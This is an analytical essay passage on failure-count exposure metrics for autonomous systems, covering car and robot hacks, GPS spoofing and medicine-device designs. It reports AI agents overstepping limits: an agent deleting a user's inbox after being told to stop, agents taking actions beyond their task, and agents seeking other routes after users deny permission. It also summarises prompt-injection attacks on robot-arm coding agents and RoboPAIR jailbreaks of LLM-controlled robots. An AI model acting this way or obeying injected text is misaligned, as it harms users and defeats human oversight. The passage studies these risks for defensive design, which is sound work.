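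Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This replaces a required confirmation with a local alternative, as the Wollongong group would recommend. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution, and, as in the defibrillator example, a car that requests them less often has fewer chances to have a wrong decision corrected. The outage information presumably also comes from outside the car, so it helps only if a car that doesn't receive it can still get across.

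### Attacks: the Jeep, the portals and the robots

An attack shows what an outsider can reach through a connection, whether or not the machine needs that connection to work. The best documented case involved an ordinary car with a human driver.

From 2010 onwards, researchers showed that they could take over physical functions of a car by injecting messages into its internal network. Critics replied that an attacker would need to get close to the car. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered this objection by remotely attacking an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They got in through the cellular connection of its entertainment system, UConnect, and from there reached other systems in the car. This was possible because the entertainment unit in a modern car commonly connects to its electronic control units, which can number as many as 200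 (CIO, *Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles after Jeep hack*).

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described the opening in *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). Some UConnect systems had services that accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network, so an attacker needed access to that network. The two researchers could disable the transmission until the driver stopped and restarted the car. At low speeds they could also kill the engine, apply the brakes abruptly or disable them. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

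The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own car, and Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no unlawful remote hack of any of its vehicles. According to CIO, Miller spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of vulnerable vehicles on the road. PBS reported that the company recalled roughly 1.4 million. The recall covered every car with certain radios and touchscreens, so that figure counts cars that might have had the weakness, whether or not an attacker had reached them.

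Two people at a distance could disable the Jeep's brakes through its Sprint connection. A count of failures that stop the car from braking would still give the connection a contribution of zero, as it would for the implant that only sends reports, because the brakes and transmission would have worked as before if the network had gone down. This is the weak point in the claim that isolation removes a connection's contribution. A brake that works without the network is independent of it, but it is isolated only if nothing that arrives over the network can reach the brake. The CERT Coordination Center asks for isolation, the stricter property, when it advises manufacturers to separate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications, or to limit access to them carefully.

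The carrier's network also provided the quickest repair. According to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*, Sprint blocked access to the port, or numbered network entrance, that the attack had used. Fiat Chrysler says the network measures were in place on 23 July 2015 and required nothing from owners. The software update that closed the listening services inside the car had to reach each vehicle separately, through a dealer or a USB drive. The attack needed both the carrier's open route and the car's open service, so closing either one was enough to stop it.

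In later cases, attackers got in through the manufacturer's website. In September 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and three colleagues disclosed flaws in a Kia dealer portal that had let them locate, unlock and start cars using only a licence plate number, whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's connected service. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah reported a similar flaw in a portal for Subaru employees, which covered cars with the company's Starlink service in the United States, Canada and Japan. Both companies fixed the flaws before these disclosures.

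The weakness in these cases was in the check on who could send commands, not in the cars, which carried out commands from the manufacturer's real server. An analyst with a complete diagram of a Kia would not have found it. The cars could also be driven normally with the portal offline, so here too the connection gave access to the cars without making them depend on it.

External connections have also exposed robots to attack. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several Unitree robots. The robots shared the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone within radio range who knew the keys could take full control, and one compromised robot could attack others nearby. Earlier that year, Makris and Finisterre had found a remote-access service that Unitree had left on its Go1 robot dogs. The service listed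 about 1,900 of the dogs. A robot dog can walk without either connection. The Bluetooth flaw also shows that an external connection doesn't have to involve the internet, although an attacker had to be near the first robot.

None of these attacks tested the claim that a required connection raises E1, so they don't refute it. They show that a connection can expose the user to harm even when it adds nothing to the count of failures. The San Francisco outage is a better test of dependence. It supports the claim, but the claim should also cover connections that a machine seldom needs, because these can become required under stress.

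### Unknown parts and shared suppliers

To count what an external connection adds, a designer has to list what the connection depends on, and that list has no natural end. The server needs electricity, the power station needs fuel, and the fuel supplier needs a working payment system. Robertson and Munoz allow the analyst to treat an input as "externally available" and stop there, but two analysts who stop at different points will get different totals. When comparing two designs, it makes sense to stop at the same boundary in both.

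Much of the list may also be secret. SFCTA reports that, at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot work out how many simultaneous requests would cause a backlog. Two months before the hearing, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company was withholding other details.

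An analyst can still enter an unknown system as a single part. If the machine requires it and it has no substitute, it adds at least 1 to E1. This minimum is enough to compare a design that needs the connection with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, but not to distinguish between two designs that rely on different cloud providers. Both providers would enter as 1, even if only one had a backup data centre.

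A complete list would also go out of date. In July 2015, Sprint changed the exposure of every affected Jeep by closing a port on its own network, and a carrier could open one just as easily. In San Francisco the change was gradual. Waymo says that it established its confirmation protocols early in its deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. A diagram of one car and its remote helpers could have stayed the same while the number of cars that might request help on the same evening grew. The designer of an implant or a robot often has no way of knowing how many other customers a supplier has.

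Machines that depend on the same supplier can also fail together, and a count for each device doesn't measure that risk. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has one single point of failure, giving it an E1 of 1, and that this part fails on one day in 1,000. If the part is inside the car and failures are independent, the operator can expect about one stranded car a day, and more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. If the part is a server that all the cars share, E1 is still 1 for every car and the average is still one stranded car a day, but all 1,000 cars are stranded on the same day.

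A thousand simultaneous failures can be much worse than a thousand separate ones. A tow service that can handle one car a day can't handle the whole fleet at once. The machines may also block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. That is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent, and counting vehicles one at a time also assumes they are independent.

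Robertson's later measure of population exposure addresses part of this. Robertson and Munoz had already noticed that power, fuel and financial transaction systems contribute exposure to many services, so improving one of these systems benefits every service that relies on it. A designer can include this information in an ordinary count by noting how many units share each single point of failure. In the fleet of 1,000 cars, a part inside one car would be marked 1 and the shared server 1,000.

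## Does a count of failures also measure manipulation and misuse?

The published metric covers only part of manipulation and misuse. Manipulation means an outsider makes a system act wrongly by corrupting its parts, links or inputs. The metric counts the ways an output can fail to arrive, but a manipulator usually wants a wrong output to arrive. For example, the metric covers an attacker who deprives a patient of a dose by cutting the link to a medicine capsule, but not one who forges a message on that link to give the patient a dose they shouldn't have.

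Some attackers want the system to fail to act. An extortionist might threaten to disable an implant, and the published count suits that case well. For wrongful actions, the analyst needs a second count, which identifies the parts that could produce the unwanted output and how many of them would have to go wrong together.

Robertson and Munoz require a defibrillator to fire "when and only when required", which rules out harm from both missed shocks and unneeded ones. But their calculation tests only for missed shocks, because it checks that everything needed for a shock is working.

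### Two counts for one device

A hypothetical device that releases medicine inside the body needs a battery, a command and an actuator, which opens the reservoir. The command comes from a remote service through four parts outside the device: a server, a login system, a router and a relay. Any of the four could lose a command or forge one. The designer can also add a local unit inside the device that decides whether to release the medicine.

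| Source of the command | Failure to act | Wrongful action |
|---|---|---|
| Outside chain only | {6, 0} | {5, 0} |
| Local unit OR outside chain | {2, 4} | {6, 0} |
| Local unit only | {3, 0} | {2, 0} |
| Local unit AND outside chain | {7, 0} | {1, 4} |

With the outside chain only, the battery, the actuator and the four outside parts can each prevent a release, which gives six single points of failure. Five of these can also cause an unwanted release. The actuator can stick open, and each of the four outside parts can forge a command, but a dead battery can't cause an unwanted release.

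If either source can order a release, only the battery or the actuator can prevent one by itself. The local unit and any one of the four outside parts can also prevent a release if both fail. But the actuator, the local unit and each outside part can now cause an unwanted release by itself. The backup therefore removes four single points of failure from the count for prevented releases and adds one to the count for unwanted releases.

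With only the local unit, three parts can block a release. Two of them, the unit and the actuator, can also cause one.

If both sources must agree, all seven parts are necessary and any of them can block a release. A forged command from outside is no longer enough to cause an unwanted dose, because the local unit has to be wrong at the same time. The actuator is then the only part that can cause an unwanted dose alone, though four pairs can also cause one.

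A designer who counted only failures to act would rank this last design worst, although it has the fewest single causes of a wrong dose. Which count matters more depends on how each failure would harm the patient. A capsule that releases nothing passes harmlessly through the body, so the designer has good reason to require agreement. The case for a backup is stronger in a defibrillator, because the wearer may die if it does nothing.

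Robertson and colleagues describe an autonomous capsule that already requires this kind of agreement. A remote system recommends an action, and a "consequence engine" in the capsule passes the signal on only if the action meets its ethical standards. They take the idea from the roboticists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield. In a count of failures to act, this check is one more part that can block the medicine, so adding it makes the design look worse.

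Robertson and colleagues also consider placing the check outside the robot, but warn that this would considerably increase exposure to malicious agents. The second count shows why, since an outsider who controls a link carrying both the recommendation and the check to the capsule can forge both.

The same problem can arise when the check is inside the device. If each of the four outside parts could also send the local unit a false software update, each could corrupt that unit and forge the matching command. The last design's count for wrongful actions would then return to {5, 0}.

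### Why one combined count doesn't work

Missed and unwanted doses have to be counted separately. A single count of everything that violates "when and only when" gives {6, 0}, {7, 0}, {3, 0} and {7, 0} for the four designs, in the order of the table. The two designs with a local unit and an outside chain both get {7, 0}, although one protects against missed doses and the other against unwanted ones, a difference that a designer needs to see.

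In the published method, a part either works or fails. The second count takes more work because the analyst has to distinguish a part that goes silent from one that does the wrong thing, which gives each part up to three states. A truth table for seven parts grows from 2⁷ = 128 rows to as many as 3⁷ = 2,187. Some parts have only two states, like the battery, which either works or goes silent.

Accidents and attacks also differ in how often they produce each state. A worn-out router usually drops messages, and random damage rarely turns a message into a valid order to release medicine. An attacker who controls the router can produce that order deliberately. Leaving out wrongful actions may therefore be a tolerable simplification for accidental failures alone, but it is much harder to justify for attacks.

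### Voting

Adding a second channel reduces one kind of harm but increases the other. Three channels can reduce both if the device acts only when at least two of them agree. It then takes two silent channels to prevent an action and two corrupted channels to cause a wrong action. If each channel counts as one part, there are three possible pairs, so the exposure is {0, 3, 0} for both kinds of harm.

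Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting and commonly use it in industrial safety systems, for example to shut down a chemical process when the pressure gets too high. A single faulty pressure sensor can't prevent a necessary shutdown by sticking at a low reading, or cause a needless one by sticking at a high reading. Needless shutdowns can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

If a device has n channels and acts when k of them agree, it takes n − k + 1 silent channels to prevent an action and k corrupted channels to cause a wrong one. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so a designer with a fixed number of channels can increase protection against one failure only by reducing protection against the other.

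This makes the limit that Robertson and colleagues propose for life-threatening outputs, with E1 and E2 both zero, harder to meet than it looks. Three channels can meet it for failures to act if any one can trigger the output, but then any one can also trigger it wrongly. To meet the limit for both failures to act and wrong triggers, a device needs at least five channels, three of which must agree. Its exposure would then be {0, 0, 10} for each type of error.

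These figures leave out the battery, the actuator and the part that compares the votes. They are also valid only if no single password gives access to every channel.

### Deceiving a machine whose parts all work

An outsider can also deceive a machine when nothing in it or its connections is broken or corrupted. The standard civilian GPS signal includes no proof of its source, so a receiver can accept a counterfeit one. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin, led by Todd Humphreys, tested this on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with the owner's permission. The counterfeit signal set off no alarm and made the yacht appear to drift off course. When the crew corrected for the apparent drift, they steered the yacht off its real course.

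An attacker who jams the GPS signal causes a loss of position, which the published metric can count, but one who counterfeits the signal leaves every part working and every input present. GPS therefore contributes to both the failure count and the manipulation count, for different reasons. A backup that takes over when the signal disappears won't help against a counterfeit, but a second source that must agree with GPS, such as an onboard motion sensor, would.

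Other sensors have similar openings. In 2015 the security researcher Jonathan Petit and colleagues showed they could make a car's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detect objects that weren't there. When a car brakes for such an object, its lidar and brakes are working and its program is doing what its designers intended.

Prompt injection is the equivalent for AI systems that read text. An outsider hides instructions in material such as an email, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. In this case the programs moved a robot arm, and the agents could also read emails, files and web pages. In one test, an injected email misstated how far a joint could turn, and the agent reduced the limit in the arm's settings from 320 degrees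 to 40.

The arm could then no longer reach much of its workspace, so the manipulation led to a failure to act. The false limit would also have remained for later users, so Sun and Zhang counted the attack as successful once the agent had saved the change, whether or not the arm moved. In another test, the arm pressed a key that approved the installation of malicious software, bypassing the confirmation that the agent's own software would have required.

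### Misuse of a working robot

In misuse, an outsider uses a working system for their own harmful purpose. The exposure metric counts failures from the point of view of whoever depends on the system's output, which in this case is the attacker. A robot with many single points of failure is less useful to the attacker. Redundancy makes the robot more dependable for anyone who controls it, including someone who wants to hurt a bystander.

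The early evidence on robots controlled by language models comes from Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. A jailbreak is wording that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Their program, RoboPAIR, used one language model to rewrite harmful requests until the model in the robot complied. They tested three systems with different levels of access:

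- NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving language model to which they had full access
- a wheeled Jackal robot from Clearpath Robotics, whose planner was GPT-4o and to which they had partial access
- Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5 and which they could reach only through spoken requests.

The tasks included detonating a bomb, covert surveillance, finding weapons and colliding with people. The robots refused direct requests, but RoboPAIR often reached an attack success rate of 100%. The Dolphins test involved no moving car. An attack succeeded if the model produced a dangerous driving plan for a short video clip, such as driving through a stop sign. Robey and colleagues describe the Go2 result as the first successful jailbreak of a commercially deployed robot.

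GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, cautions that such attacks take a lot of computation and considerable access to the target model, which could limit their use in practice. The need for access applies less to the Go2, since the attackers needed only to talk to it. The survey adds that earlier, improvised jailbreaks often failed to produce any physical action.

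Newer studies cover more systems and subtler triggers. Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), reports that a suite of 230 malicious queries worked against several frameworks that turn language into robot actions. It also describes the Shawshank benchmark, in which cues in the robot's surroundings caused hazardous behaviour without any explicit malicious instruction. Shawshank's attack success rate was a 2.5-fold improvement on that of BadRobot, an earlier attack.

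The most recent results come from Sun and Zhang, whose benchmark has 36 simulated tasks of three kinds: innocent requests that are dangerous in the particular scene, malicious requests, and innocent requests with injected instructions. They tested three OpenAI models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of five settings. In each setting, between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe outcome, and no model ever refused a task or asked for confirmation.

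No model refused, so outcomes were safe only when an attempt failed, for example through clumsiness. A lower rate of unsafe outcomes is therefore no sign of better judgement. Greater skill made the robot more useful to the attacker. GPT-6 Astra, the model run at three levels of effort, had an unsafe outcome in half of the malicious tasks at low effort and in all of them at high effort.

The percentages fit small samples of 17 innocent requests, seven or eight malicious ones and 11 injections per setting, so the range for injections, from 82% to 91%, is the difference between nine successes and ten. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real arm, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. Three produced offensive drawings or writing on a whiteboard, and two damaged or risked damaging a computer part with water. These tasks were much milder than carrying a bomb, so the results don't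 show that models have become more willing to do that since 2024.

The exposure metric starts at E1, where one failure is enough to cause harm, so it has no term for a robot that harms someone on request without any failure. An analyst could record this case as an E0 of 1. If the robot has one safeguard that would refuse the request, the failure of that safeguard belongs in E1. If it has two independent safeguards, both must fail for the harm to occur, and that pair of failures belongs in E2.

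Safeguards bring back the trade-off from the medicine device, because an action now needs both a request and the safeguard's approval. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails, programs that check a robot's plans, under five jailbreak attacks. With GPT-4o as the planner, the guardrail RoboSafe prevented harm best, with 5.75% of attacks leading to a hazard on average. But the robot completed only 11.33% of safe tasks with RoboSafe, the lowest share for any guardrail tested. A robot without a guardrail also fails some tasks, so RoboSafe may not have caused all of these failures.

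The benchmark also measures guardrail bypasses separately from harm. Attacks bypassed another guardrail, RoboGuard, 82% of the time but led to a hazard only 24% of the time, because RoboGuard could still replan the robot's actions after missing the initial violation. Counting every bypass as a harmful action would make RoboGuard look much worse than it was.

### Can untrusted input count as a weakness?

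An email inbox that an AI system reads fits the definition of a weakness because an outsider can put corrupting text in it. If one hidden instruction in the inbox could make the system act wrongly, the inbox adds 1 to the E1 for wrongful actions.

The analyst should count channels rather than messages. An inbox may receive mail from millions of people and a web search may return any of billions of pages, but each is one opening that a designer could close or restrict. Sun and Zhang's agents had at least three channels: emails, updates that claimed to come from a vendor, and output from the driver, the software that reports the robot arm's state. A camera is also a channel, because anything in view may influence the robot.

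Deciding what else has to fail is harder. The inbox delivers the attacker's email correctly, and the mistake is the model treating the text as an instruction. If the model's ability to resist counts as a separate barrier, the attack needs two failures and moves to E2. But nine or ten of 11 injections succeeded in Sun and Zhang's tests, so the model's resistance shouldn't count as much as a reliable barrier would.

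A stricter rule would count a barrier only if it works regardless of what the attacker writes. A model's training wouldn't count, because its success depends on the attacker's wording. A physical stop that keeps an arm out of a dangerous position would count, and so would a settings file that the agent has no permission to change. Signed commands, which prove who sent them, would block the forgeries in the medicine example but not a misleading email that an authorised agent reads and acts on.

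The rule is cautious, but it treats a model that resists 99% of injections the same as one that resists none. To distinguish between them, a designer needs an attack success rate, which the metric excludes because it is an estimate of likelihood. The count can still show how many inputs could corrupt the decision and whether there is an independent check between those inputs and the actuator.

Misuse fits the definition less well. A malicious owner's request isn't a corrupted input, because the owner is authorized to give commands. Counting each person who can command the robot as a weakness would, by the same logic, make the driver of any car a weakness too. It seems clearer to treat misuse as a separate output, such as "the robot harms a bystander on request", and count the safeguards that would have to fail.

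### Which actions are wrongful?

A count of failures to act starts from a single statement of what the machine should deliver. Wrongful actions have no such starting point, because a machine can do the wrong thing in many ways. The analyst has to list the harms first, and a list covers only what somebody thought of. This brings back a problem that the Wollongong group found in ordinary risk analysis.

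A machine that can do little has fewer wrongful actions to list. The autonomous capsule can only stop and release medicine, so an analyst can consider what would happen if it did each at the wrong time and place. Sun and Zhang's agents could use almost any object within the arm's reach, and the researchers' categories of harm range from injury and property damage to tampering with computers and producing prohibited images. Narrowing a machine's scope, which Robertson and colleagues require on ethical grounds, therefore also makes its wrongful actions easier to count.

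Robertson and colleagues recognise that harm is difficult to define. They ask designers, among other things, whether a person can specify what others would find harmful, including loss of privacy, humiliation and embarrassment as well as injury. What counts as harm also depends on circumstances, since someone shipwrecked without clothes would care more about being rescued than about being seen. Robertson and colleagues judge that designers generally can't meet such criteria at present, and recommend reducing a robot's autonomy until designers can.

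One way to build the list is ethical hazard analysis. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a long-established safety method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A group takes each function of a robot and asks what would happen if that function departed from the user's expectations. The group uses seven guide words to identify possible departures: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. "Never" describes a failure to act, and most of the others suggest wrongful actions.

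They tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot that assists people at home. They examined its physical design and two of its functions: suggesting exercises and offering a video call to a user who seems lonely. They recorded 21 ethical hazards, including loss of privacy, deception and loss of human autonomy. The British standard on robot ethics that they used for comparison did not fully cover two of the hazards. One was that a user might begin to doubt their own feelings because the robot kept suggesting they were lonely.

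This is modest evidence. The participants were the five authors, some hazards appear under more than one function, and the group lacked time to discuss every guide word. They never reached Ari's third function, reminding users to take their medication. The method also starts from the user's expectations, and none of the 21 hazards involves an outside attacker. It is useful for an exposure analysis because it produces outputs to examine, but the analyst still has to work out which parts or inputs an attacker could corrupt to cause each one.

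For the medicine device, "more" suggests an overdose, "early" suggests a dose at the wrong time, and "never" suggests a missed dose. Each harm needs its own count because different parts may be responsible. If the reservoir holds only one safe dose, no forged command can cause an overdose, so the exposure for that harm is {0, 0}. The exposure for a dose at the wrong time is still {5, 0} in the design with only an outside chain.

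## Is an autonomous system more exposed than one a person controls?

An autonomous system can be more or less exposed than one a person controls, depending on the connections each version needs and on what the person can do when something breaks. Robertson and colleagues expect autonomy to raise exposure because they regard the person as a second line of defence.

Their test requires an autonomous system's exposure to be "no larger than a nonautonomous system". Elsewhere they describe the nonautonomous system as a controlled version of the same technology, meaning the same device with a person making the decisions.

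This test is easy to apply if no entry in the autonomous design's exposure is higher than the matching entry for the controlled one. It can't rank {2, 9} against {3, 1}, because the first design has fewer single points of failure and the second has fewer pairs. The 2019 paper has no rule for such cases.

### The person as a second line of defence

Robertson and colleagues argue that when a person works with a partly automated machine, the output fails only if both fail. When the machine works alone, a single failure is enough because nobody can intervene. They call this "intuitively obvious". In the metric's notation, removing the person turns pairs in E2 into single points of failure in E1.

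The argument assumes an OR relation:

output = machine OR person.

A pilot who can fly the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects fits this description. The pilot must notice the failure in time and have controls that still work without the autopilot.

But many people who work with machines are in an AND relation:

output = machine AND person.

A crane can't lift a load if its operator is ill, and the operator can't lift the load by hand if the crane breaks. The operator therefore adds 1 to E1. Replacing the operator with a program that counts as one part leaves E1 unchanged.

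Like the local unit in the medicine device, a person who must approve each action provides a second defence against wrongful actions, but also adds one more way to block necessary ones.

### Counting the parts of two capsules

Robertson and colleagues apply their test to two versions of the camera capsule. In the first, a doctor looks at the images and decides whether to halt the capsule or release medicine. In the second, hypothetical version, a remote system analyses the images over the internet and recommends an action, which the capsule's consequence engine then checks.

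The paper gives no totals. The tally below compares the 13 single points of failure already counted for the doctor's version, including imaging, with a count made the same way for the autonomous version. It leaves out parts that, according to the paper, would probably have a spare, such as the doctor's monitor.

| Where the part is | Controlled by a doctor | Autonomous, with remote diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
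| Imaging, in the capsule | 6: battery, lights, camera, compression program, frame selection, transmitter | The same 6 |
| Radio equipment at the clinic | 2: receiver, transmitter | The same 2 |
| Decision | 2: doctor, doctor's control | 1: consequence engine |
| Release, in the capsule | 3: receiver, decoder, actuator | 4: receiver, decoder, switch, actuator |
| Subtotal | 13 | 13 |
| Outside the clinic | None | At least 2: internet connection, remote diagnosis |
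| E1 | 13 | At least 15 |

By this count, the autonomous capsule fails the test, but the margin is small and depends on how the parts are counted. The switch appears only in the autonomous list, although the doctor's capsule must also contain something that turns the actuator on. Adding a switch to the doctor's version raises its E1 to 14. In the other direction, the internet connection and the remote diagnosis each count as one part, which is a minimum.

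### The doctor on the list of weaknesses

The lists conflict with the argument about a second line of defence. Robertson and colleagues name the doctor as a single point of failure for both imaging and medication. This is correct for a capsule with no autonomy, since no medicine comes out if the doctor is unavailable. But the doctor and the machine must then both work, so the doctor can't also be the machine's backup. If the lights fail, the doctor sees only darkness, and if the battery fails, the capsule can't respond to the doctor's commands. The doctor's presence doesn't move any of the other 12 parts to E2.

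The argument works better for a broader output, such as "the patient gets a diagnosis this month". If the capsule fails, the doctor can order another one or examine the patient with a conventional endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera. The capsule and the second examination are then in an OR relation. But a patient whose autonomous capsule failed could have the same second examination if somebody noticed the failure. This safeguard depends on whether the clinic keeps monitoring its patients, which it could do with either capsule.

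The paper also assumes that the clinic has a spare monitor but no spare doctor. In a hospital with another qualified doctor on duty, the doctor belongs in E2, and the controlled capsule's E1 falls to 12. A second diagnostic service would likewise lower the autonomous capsule's E1.

The doctor doesn't protect the patient from a forged command either. The controlled capsule has no listed part between the decoder and the actuator, so an outsider who imitates the clinic's transmitter could release the medicine without the doctor's involvement. The autonomous capsule has a consequence engine between them. If the engine judges the action independently, it gives the autonomous capsule a second line of defence that the controlled one lacks.

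### Which version needs the images?

A second difficulty is that, for the release of medicine, Robertson and colleagues include all of the imaging system's exposure in the autonomous version but leave it out of the doctor-controlled one. As published, their lists contain seven single points of failure for the doctor-controlled version and at least 15 for the autonomous one.

The doctor decides from the same images and, according to the paper, does all the interpretation. A doctor could release medicine by timing alone, but that would be a different and worse service. Including imaging in both versions reduces the gap from eight to two.

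The remaining two, the internet connection and the remote diagnosis, come from the decision to analyse the images somewhere else. A doctor who controlled the capsule over the internet from another city would add the same connection without making the capsule autonomous. The comparison therefore shows that remote services add exposure, but not that autonomy does.

### A capsule that decides on board

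A third version would analyse the images inside the capsule, which would separate the two effects. To release medicine, it would need a battery, lights, a camera, a diagnostic program, a consequence engine, a switch and an actuator. If the program and the chip that runs it count as one part, E1 is 7, about half that of the capsule the doctor controls, so the most autonomous of the three designs would be the least exposed to a failure to act.

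Parts of such a capsule already exist. *WCE-SqueezeNet* (Busia, Pinna and Meloni, 2026) ran an image classifier on a chip meant to fit a capsule measuring 11 by 26 millimetres. The classifier took 61 milliseconds per image, or about 16 images a second, while commercial capsules typically capture two to six. *eNCApsulate* (Krumb and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) marked areas of bleeding and estimated distances on another microcontroller small enough for a capsule.

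Local analysis also saves power. The capsule stops working if its battery fails, and it may take 8 to 11 hours to pass through the body. Busia and colleagues estimate that sending out only suspicious images would cut transmission energy by up to 68%. The bleeding sensor in *A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System for Edge-AI-Based Classification of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) used about 88% less energy when it classified bleeding on board before transmitting.

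None of this hardware decides on a treatment. The capsule that Busia and colleagues envisage sends suspicious images to doctors, who make the diagnosis. The doctors can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because they see only the images the capsule sends.

The classifier isn't accurate enough to release medicine based on one image. It was right 98.88% of the time on images showing healthy tissue or one of three diseases. On another collection, in which every image showed a polyp (a growth on the lining of the gut), it missed about one image in five (80.4% accuracy). One examination can produce 50,000 images, so if one healthy image in a hundred set off a false alarm, there could be up to 500 false alarms, each of which could make the capsule release medicine wrongly.

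Requiring several images to agree would help. Busia and colleagues detected every polyp they examined when they counted all the images of each one. The consequence engine would help less if it relied on the same camera, because a bubble or food that misled the diagnostic program might mislead the engine too. The third version's low E1 covers failures to act, but its count of wrongful actions could be higher than that of a capsule whose images a doctor sees first.

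### Drones and surgical robots

Outside medicine, autonomy removes single points of failure in some military drones. A remotely piloted drone depends on its pilot, control station and radio link, and a jammer can break that link from a distance. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have fitted attack drones with onboard guidance that keeps the drone on course for a chosen target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Once the guidance takes over, the drone no longer needs the pilot or the link.

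The effect on wrongful actions is the opposite. A pilot who has lost the link can't call off an attack if the guidance has locked on to the wrong vehicle or if a civilian appears. As with the stalled robotaxis, a count that considers only the users would leave out the people harmed by such errors.

Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. The fibre can snag or break, which makes it a new single point of failure, but radio jamming has no effect on it. A person remains in control throughout, so the exposure to jamming came from the radio link, which designers can remove with or without autonomy.

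Many civilian drones use autonomy as a backup for the pilot, flying back to their launch point if they lose the control signal.

Surgical robots also show how a remote operator can add exposure. According to *Raven* (2019), a review of research with two generations of an open surgical robot, remote operation was still the main way to control these robots, and security against online adversaries was a very important issue. Research on autonomy was limited and mostly concerned single tasks such as inserting a needle or suturing.

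*To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) tested attacks on the Raven II, a two-armed robot that a surgeon controls from a separate console. Commands travel to the robot over a network, and video and touch feedback travel back. An attacker on that network could override the surgeon's commands or stop the robot with a single message that triggered its emergency stop.

The surgeon's skill was no protection, since the attacker acted between the surgeon and the robot. A robot that sutured by itself wouldn't need a link to the surgeon during that task. When the surgeon is in the same room as the robot, the link doesn't have to cross an outside network, and the team can stop the robot and finish the operation by hand, which is a real OR relation. Researchers have also tried the Raven II in the Mojave desert, and a patient in such a place might have nobody nearby who could take over.

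These cases support a narrower claim than the one in the 2019 paper. A person who is close enough to do the job another way lowers the exposure to failures to act. But a person may raise exposure if the machine needs a long connection only so that they can control it.

### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A person's value as a second line of defense against wrongful actions depends on how often they refuse them. The best recent evidence concerns AI agents that handle email, files and purchases. Many of these agents ask their users to approve certain actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private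 messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the agent's actions. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%). Some of these approvals were sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the rate was still 32%, and about a third of the group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

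In a second group, a language model reviewed each action first and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven excessive actions, and people approved 46.1% of them. If the system had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the tasks required. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

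The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and might have been more careful if they had. Still, the figures show why counting an approver as a full second safeguard can mislead. Suppose an agent goes beyond its task once in 100 actions. An independent safeguard that fails once in 100 times would let through one such action in 10,000. A person who approves 40% of them would let through one in 250. An exposure count treats both arrangements the same, as a pair in E2.

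Reports from actual use are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains. These figures can't give a failure rate, because people seldom report the mistakes they catch.

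The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. When a user does deny permission, agents look for another way to finish the task. If the user objected to the action itself and not just the method, the agent may still do what the user meant to prevent.

Approval also comes too late if the agent acts without waiting for it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. For five of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users can't easily intervene between giving an instruction and the end of the task, so they can judge the result but don't provide a second safeguard while the agent works.

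According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant permission prompts, a language model that reviews actions automatically and that users may have little or no control over. The agent's actions are then checked by a model instead of a person. If the reviewer and the agent use the same model, one misleading text could deceive both.

An organisation can measure how much a person adds as a second line. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than its official level if its human approvals are a formality. It suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An organisation can also insert proposals with deliberate errors, block them from taking effect, and see whether reviewers notice. An analyst could include a person in E2 only if that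 person passes such a test, and report the catch rate next to the count.

### What is a fair baseline?

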